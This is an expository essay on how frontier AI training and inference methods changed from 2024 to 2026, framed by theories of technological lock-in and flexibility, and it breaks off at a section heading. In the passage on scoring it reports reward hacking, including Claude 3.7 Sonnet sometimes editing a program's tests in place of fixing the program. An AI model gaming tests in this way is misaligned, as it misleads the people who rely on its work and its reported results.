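# Method changes in deep learning from 2024 to 2026 as evidence of flexibility

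## What it means for a technology to be flexible, and the layers of a frontier AI system

Large language models are computer programs that take in text and predict how it continues. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. The most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models, come from a few laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

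Between 2024 and 2026 these laboratories changed much of how they work. They began to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains models on their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. They let finished models compute for far longer before answering. They moved large models to mixture-of-experts designs, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. They also repeatedly rebuilt attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text, to handle long inputs. But every leading model is still a neural network, and developers still train it by gradient descent, a decades-old procedure of many small corrections. They still run this training on accelerators, which are chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel.

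One could cite the first set of facts as evidence that AI is unusually flexible, and the second as evidence that it is stuck. Flexibility here means how quickly and cheaply people can change part of a technology once they have a reason to. Lock-in means that past investment makes a technology costly to leave, even if a better one exists. Both ideas are older than language models, and most of the thinking about them comes from work on cars, power stations, railways and typewriters.

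### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave the problem its best-known form. He asked why societies so often fail to correct harmful technologies. To avoid a harm, people must know about it and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today these effects are plain, and the car is very hard to alter.

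Technologies become hard to change partly through entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around them and come to depend on them, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, returned to Collingridge's original books and found other causes that later writers tend to leave out. One is competition, because rival firms or states can become so attached to one picture of the future that they compete only to perfect it and stop looking at alternatives. Another is the dogmatism of experts, who protect their employers' chosen technology from criticism.

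The four signs of scale are long lead time, large units, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling trace entrenchment and dogmatism to particular chapters of the 1980 book, but credit the signs of scale jointly to that book and Collingridge's *The Management of Scale* (1992). The cases behind these signs include nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such technologies may be cheap per unit of output once they run, but if the decision to build them was wrong, society bears heavy losses and waits a long time for the correction.

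The list suggests that the layers of a frontier AI system should be assessed separately. A data centre shows all four signs of scale, while a revised training method shows hardly any, although the run that tests it can be expensive. Competition could help or hinder flexibility. It gives laboratories a reason to copy a rival's improvement within months, but it may also keep all of them improving the same kind of system.

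Collingridge held that people decide about new technologies in ignorance of their effects, and that better forecasting would not solve this. He advised them to choose what they can correct. For Collingridge, a decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little harm, and when they can soon undo it. He treated three rules as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. As Genus and Stirling explain, this favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs wherever nobody knows what a remedy would cost. Collingridge even said that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. He was concerned with whether the wider society could change course, which is a separate question from whether developers can.

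Croy identified a weakness in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the price of monitoring exhaust fumes, so nobody could have said how much flexibility was worth buying. A firm racing to be first to market may reasonably buy very little. Collingridge answered that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system alone, without forecasting what will happen to it. Croy replied that such a judgement cannot show that the flexibility is worth its price. Croy seems right about the price, but Collingridge's answer is enough for finding out which parts of a technology are easy to change.

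The dilemma also looks less absolute than it did in 1980. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares it with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but varies greatly from case to case. Nuclear power shows that a rigid technology can still be open to supervision. Collingridge saw it as the clearest instance of his dilemma, but the article counts it among the successes of risk management, partly because competent organisations run a small number of plants with several layers of safety equipment.

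### Path dependence and increasing returns

Economists approached the same subject by asking why inferior technologies sometimes survive. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the typewriter keyboard as an example of path dependence, in which remote events, including accidents, have an important influence on where a sequence of economic changes ends. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout by trial and error while trying to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that did not need the layout were already on sale. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

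David gave three causes. The first was technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keyboard. The second was economies of scale, since each new user of QWERTY made the whole system cheaper for the next. The third was investment that was hard to undo, in this case the typists' training. Typists could not easily retrain, so makers adapted the keyboards, which they could change at little cost. AI researchers call a similar effect in their field the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds partly because it suits existing chips.

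Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned this kind of story into a model. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a version with numbers; in Puffert, in *Path dependence*, two kinds of buyer arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. The first kind starts with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the second kind has the reverse. Every earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff for everyone. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier adoptions, a buyer who naturally prefers B will switch to A when

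8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, that is, when *a* − *b* > 20.

From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead can only grow. The same holds for B if it gets that far ahead. When the two kinds of buyer are equally common and arrive in random order, the lead drifts up and down like a running count of heads minus tails, and chance determines which of the two thresholds it eventually crosses.

Neither technology is better for everyone in this first version, but in Arthur's second version B would be better for everyone if it were widely adopted. A's return to a buyer starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first buyer chooses A because it offers the higher return, and each later buyer does the same because B's return stays at 4 until someone adopts it. After 90 adoptions A's return is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 after the same number.

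Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the chief critics of this literature, objected that people can see such traps coming. By Puffert's account, they argued that a seller of B could sell below cost at first and recover the loss later. They also disputed the keyboard story, citing studies in which the rival Dvorak layout had an advantage of at most 2 to 6 percent. Puffert answers that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new and untested, which is also when early choices matter most.

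How much of this applies to AI depends on who has to switch. A laboratory choosing a training method for its next model is a single organisation with a large budget. It can test an unfamiliar method on small models and pay for the early, unprofitable stage itself, so it is less likely to get locked in the way Arthur describes. Chips and shared programming tools are more like the typewriter, because manufacturers, cloud companies, programmers and laboratories all gain from using what the others use.

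The dispute over the Dvorak keyboard layout also shows that a technology's persistence is not enough to establish lock-in. A technology may persist because switching away from it is difficult or expensive, which is lock-in, or because nobody has found anything better. Gradient descent has remained in use for decades, but that alone does not show which explanation applies.

### Paradigms, trajectories and nested designs

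A technology can change quickly while continuing in one direction. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi offered terms for describing this. He was dissatisfied with explanations that attributed technical progress to market demand alone or science alone. He borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, to mean the view an industry's engineers share of what kind of thing they are building and which problems are worth solving. A trajectory is the path of improvement that follows from that view. For example, once engineers have settled on the microprocessor, they know to aim for more computing capacity, and rapid progress can continue for decades without anyone reconsidering that choice.

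Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken (2006), in *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs, Technological Innovations, and Industrial Change*, treat a product as a hierarchy of parts, in which core parts affect many of the product's functions and peripheral parts affect few. Choosing a petrol engine for a car, for example, limits the choice of fuel tank, exhaust and gearbox, while choosing the seat fabric limits almost nothing else. On this view, we would expect designers to revise peripheral parts often and core parts rarely, and a count of changes is not very informative unless we also know where in the hierarchy they occurred.

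### The layers, from chips to use

It helps to divide a frontier AI system into six layers, each of which developers can change at least partly on its own.

**Chips and data centres** are the bottom layer. The chips, called accelerators, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A data centre houses the chips and provides electricity, cooling and a network that lets thousands of chips work on one model.

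The layer above them is **number formats and software**. A chip can represent a number with 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also saves memory and, on suitable chips, allows more operations per second. The software includes kernels, small programs that specify exactly how a chip carries out an operation, and the libraries researchers use to run them.

The **training rule** determines how a network learns. The adjustable numbers in the network are its parameters, also called weights. Training begins with a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the network predicts badly. The gradient gives, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

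new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The computer repeats this many thousands of times, on a fresh batch of examples each time. An optimiser is a rule for choosing the step, and developers can replace one optimiser with another without changing the principle.

The **architecture** is the set of calculations the network performs with its parameters, and their order. Nearly all frontier models descend from the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and alternates two kinds of network layers. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens to each token, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. Gradient descent works on almost any architecture for which a computer can calculate the gradient, so developers can change the architecture a great deal and keep the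 same training rule.

As a rule of thumb, if a model uses all its parameters for every token, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and running the finished model takes about 2. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers do not casually repeat the largest part of training because it takes so much compute.

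That largest part has traditionally been pretraining, the first of the **training stages**, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later training, including training on examples of good answers and various kinds of reinforcement learning. The top layer is **use at inference**, which means running the trained model. Here developers decide how much text the model may write while working towards an answer, how many attempts it makes and which tools it has.

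The structure alone suggests what a change in each layer would cost.

| Layer | What a developer would have to replace |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Equipment, perhaps buildings and power supply, and much of the software above them |
| Number formats and software | Kernels and libraries; also the chips, if their circuits do not support a new format |
| Training rule | For a new optimiser, training code and carefully tuned settings; without gradient descent, most of the methods above it as well |
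| Architecture | Kernels and, in most cases, the trained weights, which means a new pretraining run |
| Training stages | For post-training, the data, the means of checking answers and the training code; the pretrained model can stay |
| Use at inference | Settings and the software that runs the model; the weights can often stay |

These are expectations, and lower layers also depend on higher ones. Chip designers consider the architectures that laboratories use now when they plan chips for a few years later, which is one way a choice in a higher layer can become difficult to change.

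### Four measures of flexibility

Four measures make it possible to compare a change in one layer with a change in another.

Adoption lag is the time from the first public demonstration of a method at scale to its release by a rival laboratory. It corresponds to the response time that worried Collingridge, and it is the easiest of the four to assign dates to. The lag can mislead because laboratories keep much of their research secret. A rival that releases a similar model after four months may have switched in that time, or may have been working on the same idea for two years.

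Switching cost is whatever hardware, code, trained weights, data, skills or contracts a developer must replace to change a method. Laboratories seldom publish how much money a change cost, so most of the evidence is what they kept and what they rebuilt.

The third measure is whether anyone reversed the change. A laboratory that adopts a method and later drops it has shown that it can undo its choice, which is close to what Collingridge meant by corrigible. The absence of a reversal is weaker evidence, since people have no reason to reverse a change that works.

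Finally, how much a change shows about flexibility depends on what stayed the same underneath. A new training stage that runs on the same chips, with the same optimiser and much the same architecture, shows that one layer is flexible but gives no information about the others. A long run of such changes could even deepen the commitment to the layers below.

This last measure bears on the term "paradigm shift", which the field uses very loosely. Researchers and companies have applied it to new training stages, new architectures and letting a model think for longer. In Dosi's terms, whether a change is a paradigm shift depends on how one defines the paradigm. If the paradigm was to predict the next token in ever more text, then reinforcement learning for reasoning may well have broken with it. If the paradigm is to train a large neural network by gradient descent with as much computation as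 developers can afford, the same change is a step along an existing trajectory, however quickly the laboratories made it.

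## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: from OpenAI's o1 to an industry standard

Until the autumn of 2024, laboratories made chatbots in two stages. Pretraining took nearly all the computation and produced a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant. Developers trained it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that last step, people compared answers, a second network called a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and training pushed the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

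Reinforcement learning was already in use, but its reward was only an estimate of what people like. A researcher interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called this an imperfect use of the technique, because preferences are subjective, whereas a maths or programming problem has a checkable answer. Training against an estimated reward can also cause reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise the score without doing what the score should measure. When DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming fell. Reward hacking limits how much computation a laboratory can usefully put into this kind of training.

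### What o1-preview changed

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), graphs accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. Accuracy rises both with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the finished model spends on each question, which are separate ways to use computation.

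With one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME mathematics exams, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the problems, o1-preview 44.6 percent and the full o1 74.4 percent. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked at the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 at the 89th. The benefit was uneven outside mathematics and programming, and human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some natural language tasks. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of computation, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users. DeepSeek published the first detailed account of a comparable method four months later.

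### How DeepSeek-R1 learned

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with its weights and a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The report covers R1, which was the product, and R1-Zero, an experiment in which the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats a short cycle. The current model writes a group of attempts at the same question. A program gives each attempt a reward, which for a maths problem is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Each attempt then receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

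advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Gradient descent then changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

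More generally, if a fraction *p* of the attempts succeed, each correct one gets an advantage of √((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) and each wrong one gets −√(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A rare success therefore gets a large advantage, about +2.65 when 1 attempt in 8 is correct. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. So developers need problems that are hard for the current model but within its reach, and they need new ones as it improves.

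Two safeguards keep the updates small. GRPO divides the probability of an attempt under the new weights by its probability under the weights that produced it, and stops rewarding further movement once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. It also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. In one experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

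The researchers chose GRPO mainly because it needs fewer computing resources. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. This prediction is difficult because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the work that *Nature* published, compares the two methods on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual default of 0.95, but nearly as well once the researchers raised it to 1.0. DeepSeek's training software supports both methods.

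The researchers trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and a simple format: the reasoning between two markers, then the answer. They deliberately gave no instructions about how to reason. Over thousands of training steps, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy on the hardest level of a standard set of maths problems rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

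In the January report, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent at the start of training to 71.0 percent. The final score in the *Nature* version was 77.9 percent, according to Nature Asia. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the January score to 86.7 percent, above the 83.3 percent that o1 reached with the same method.

But R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it in four stages:

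1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand long, readable chains of thought.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. A new round of fine-tuning of the base model on about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were correct solutions that the second-stage model had written.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, about the same as the full o1. Press accounts tended to confuse R1, which was trained in four stages, with R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), for example, credits R1 to "pure reinforcement learning", which describes R1-Zero. DeepSeek's own *Nature* supplement attributes the vivid first-person style of R1's reasoning mainly to the company's design choices, and cautions that users may trust it more than they should.

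### Who followed, and how quickly

The table lists each laboratory's first public reasoning model and how many days after o1-preview it came out. For DeepSeek, it includes both the preview and the full release.

| Laboratory | Model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
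| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 with its "Think" mode | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Mistral | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 271 |
| Meta | Code World Model (research model for programming) | 24 September 2025 | 377 |

The median lag for the seven rivals is 158 days, whichever DeepSeek model one counts. Six of them had released something publicly within nine months. Meta is the exception, and its entry is generous, since the general-purpose Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 had no reasoning version at launch.

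The early entries are mostly previews. When DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview, it claimed that the model matched o1-preview in mathematics, but it released the weights and the method only with R1. At least part of DeepSeek's method predates the release of o1-preview on 12 September, because DeepSeek had introduced GRPO earlier in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning.

Smaller developers could build reasoning models at lower cost through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to make six small reasoning models. It fine-tuned existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, far above o1-preview. The 7-billion-parameter version scored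 55.5 percent, beating Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, distillation also worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the model.

The examples average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many. DeepSeek (2025) also released R1 under a licence that lets others train on its outputs. After that, a team with an ordinary base model could add considerable reasoning ability using only supervised fine-tuning. However, reinforcement learning was still needed to produce the original solutions, and a laboratory also needs it to surpass the models whose outputs it trains on.

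### What laboratories had to build

To train R1, DeepSeek needed problems with checkable answers, but no new chip, architecture or optimiser. The reinforcement learning set included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems from algorithm competitions, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically. They had no official tests for many of the programming problems, so they used another model to generate candidate tests. They kept the tests that accepted correct solutions and caught known mistakes.

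Reinforcement learning also needs a different training system from pretraining. Pretraining uses existing text, whereas here the model has to write several attempts at every question, which takes a lot of inference. DeepSeek divided the work into four modules. One generates attempts, another runs the reference and reward models, a third executes code and matches answers, and the last updates the weights. After most of these steps, the software clears models it no longer needs from the chips' memory to make room for the next step. One very long attempt can leave a whole cluster waiting. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that many laboratories now swap in new weights while slow attempts are still running, which can double the number of updates in a given time.

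As developers moved from exam questions to office work and software engineering, a list of answers was no longer enough, and they needed environments, simulated settings in which a model acts and a program scores the result. The public dataset SWE-rebench illustrates how much raw material this takes. Its builders began with about 450,000 proposed code changes from the software-sharing site GitHub. They accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix, all such tests passed after it, and the fix broke nothing else. The final dataset has 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty proposed changes.

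Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling reinforcement learning environments. Copies of websites on which models practise clicking and typing often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Doctors, lawyers and bankers write tasks in their own fields, and rubrics that another model can use to grade answers with no single correct form.

Scoring is the weak point of reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Patel and Kourabi, describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Anthropic greatly reduced this in its next generation by improving the environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring the training. The paper also describes changes within the laboratories, such as OpenAI merging the teams that ran models for research and for customers because fast inference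 had become part of training.

This is a switching cost, mostly in data, software and skills. It stayed low partly because laboratories could begin with maths and code, where checking answers costs almost nothing, and pay for harder domains later. They could also generate attempts on chips they already had for serving customers, during quiet hours and in different locations. The environments may make a future change more expensive, because laboratories reuse them across models, and the environments would lose much of their value if laboratories moved to a training method that didn't use them.

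### How much of the training budget it takes

The reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used little compute compared with the training of its base model, V3. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80. Including the preparation of fine-tuning data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and the base model. Training V3 took about 2.8 million hours on the same type of chip, according to DeepSeek's technical report, so R1 added roughly 5 percent. Its share of arithmetic operations was probably smaller, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

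Several laboratories stayed near that level for a while. Patel and Kourabi found in June 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small next to pretraining. They later estimated that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than 5 percent of its pretraining compute, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was still at around 5 percent in January 2026. Neither company has confirmed the analysts' estimates.

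Other labs scaled up reinforcement learning faster. OpenAI said in April 2025 that o3 had used an order of magnitude more training compute than o1. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, it showed a chart with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but it published no figures, so the chart indicates little more than the direction of change. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 gave a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining, about double R1's share less than a year earlier.

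The highest disclosed ratio comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In its February 2026 post *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor said it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base. Composer is a specialised programming model, and Cursor did not say how large the base is. The figure shows that a developer can use this much reinforcement learning productively, but not that the largest laboratories divide their compute in the same way, because a small base makes it much easier to pass 100 percent.

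Whether the share goes on rising depends on the return. Pretraining has had scaling laws for years, which let developers predict a large run from small ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 chip-hours, nearly three times what DeepSeek spent on R1, though on different chips. They fitted accuracy to an S-shaped curve:

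gain after compute *C* = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

Here *C*mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain has been achieved, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. If *B* is 1, training with nine times *C*mid yields 90 percent of the gain, and further training can add only the remaining 10 percent. The researchers found that many popular choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mostly affect how soon a run approaches its ceiling, while a few change the ceiling itself. With their preferred recipe, they successfully predicted the course of a run of 100,000 chip-hours from its earlier part. Such predictions make large investments less risky, but the ceiling also implies that, for any one recipe, base model and set of problems, more compute will eventually bring little further gain.

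### Did it replace pretraining?

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at that point and a bet on larger-scale pretraining without reasoning training. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 percent on the AIME, about four times GPT-4o's result, but the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3 percent. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July. According to Kourabi and Patel, the company meanwhile kept using GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

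Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computation in AI, reached a compatible conclusion in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025). Its researchers reasoned that spending on post-training had been so small that multiplying it was still cheap, and that doing so improved the model more per dollar than another enormous pretraining run would. They also argued that this could not last, because once reinforcement learning costs about as much as pretraining, multiplying it again requires a much larger total budget. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check either account.

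It is also hard to credit post-training with all of the gains, because a base model can get more training in next-token prediction after its first release. Developers call this mid-training and use it to add recent knowledge and to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel themselves estimate that OpenAI uses 5 to 10 trillion tokens for mid-training, which would be between a third and two thirds of the tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. If the estimate is right, "the same base model" received a great deal of additional pretraining under another name.

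Other laboratories kept scaling up pretraining. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from this. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI had fixed its own pretraining problems by January 2026 and could scale both stages again. For about a year, the cheapest improvements came from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI relied on it more than its rivals did, but it did not replace pretraining.

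### New abilities or old ones?

It is still unclear what this training adds to a model. One view is that the base model can already solve the problems but rarely succeeds on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning only makes success more frequent. The other view is that the training can produce skills the base model did not have.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92 percent, chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. The trained models scored higher when *k* was 1, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often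 overtook them. Training had apparently narrowed the range of solutions the models tried, and they could no longer solve some problems that the base models could. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) supports the same conclusion. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and the model's score on a set of maths problems rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been in the model already. But random rewards largely failed to improve Llama models and OLMo, a family of openly documented models. This is a good reason to be careful with conclusions based on Qwen alone, as many in this literature are.

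Critics of the pass@k test point out that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if another model judged that the chain of thought was also right, and the trained model kept its advantage at large *k*. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems, and it went from failing every attempt at some logic puzzles to solving them reliably. However, they started with one of the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so it had already learned a good deal of reasoning from a much larger model.

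The cleaner experiments control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented functions for manipulating strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then enabled the model to handle longer combinations it had never practised, while fine-tuning on worked examples of the same problems did not. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities when pretraining had covered the necessary elements and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. It did not help when pretraining had covered none of those elements.

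Combining known elements in new ways is a new ability in any ordinary sense, so the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Most of the experiments also used small models and far less training than is now standard at the laboratories, so the findings could differ for frontier models. DeepSeek's explanation of R1-Zero fits the middle position. In the *Nature* supplement, the company notes that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. This let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. On that account, reinforcement learning depends heavily on pretraining, and a laboratory that neglected pretraining would eventually run out of material for reinforcement learning to improve.

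## Inference-time compute: paying for capability when the model is used

Reinforcement learning made long chains of thought useful, but each chain requires inference-time compute, the computation a finished model uses while it answers. An answer with thirty times as many tokens needs roughly thirty times the computation. A laboratory can spread the cost of training over every later answer, but the cost of inference-time compute recurs with each one.

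### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let one chain of thought run longer. The model can then break a problem into steps, check its work and start again after a mistake. A longer chain takes more time as well as more compute, because the model writes one token at a time.

A developer can also run the model several times on the same question. In majority voting, the software returns the most common final answer. In best-of-N sampling, a verifier scores N answers and the software returns the highest-scoring one. The verifier may be a second network or a program that runs tests. Voting suits questions with short answers that a computer can compare, while a verifier can also choose between programs or proofs.

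Search uses the verifier to score partial answers. In beam search, for example, the model might write 16 possible first steps. The verifier scores them, the software keeps the best 4, and the model writes 4 continuations of each, making 16 candidates again. The cycle repeats until the solutions are finished. In lookahead search, the model also writes a few trial steps beyond each candidate, and the verifier scores the point those steps reach.

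For larger jobs, developers use agents, which are models that work in a loop, calling tools such as a code interpreter and reading the results. Several agents can work in parallel. For example, one copy of the model can divide up a job while other copies do the parts. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote in August 2025 that many such arrangements relied on elaborate prompts, and that they expected laboratories to start training agents to work together instead.

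All of these methods need software around the model, which developers call a harness. The harness determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work remains in its input, and what happens when a conversation becomes too long for the model to process.

### What a vote can and cannot do

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time on a two-choice question, and the software takes a majority vote of five independent samples. The vote is right if at least three samples are right:

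10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

Taking a majority vote of five samples uses five times the computation and raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent. A vote of 101 samples would raise it to about 98 percent. But voting makes a weak model less accurate. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, a vote of five lowers its accuracy to about 32 percent.

Real samples are not independent, because they come from the same weights and the same wording of the question. A misreading or a false belief therefore tends to turn up in many of them at once. A model that scores 60 percent on an exam might be right every time on 60 of 100 questions and wrong every time on the other 40, in which case voting would change nothing. In the results OpenAI published for o1, a vote of 64 samples added about nine points on the AIME mathematics exams, but on GPQA Diamond,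 a set of difficult science questions, it raised the score only from 77.3 to 78.0 percent. On the biology questions, the score fell slightly.

A model can score higher with the same number of samples if a good checker chooses among them. When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 samples, o1 reached 93 percent on the AIME. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, allowing 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when tests and a learned scorer were used to choose the submissions, compared with 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, and needed no selection because the contest's scoring checked the submissions.

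### The founding evidence of 2024

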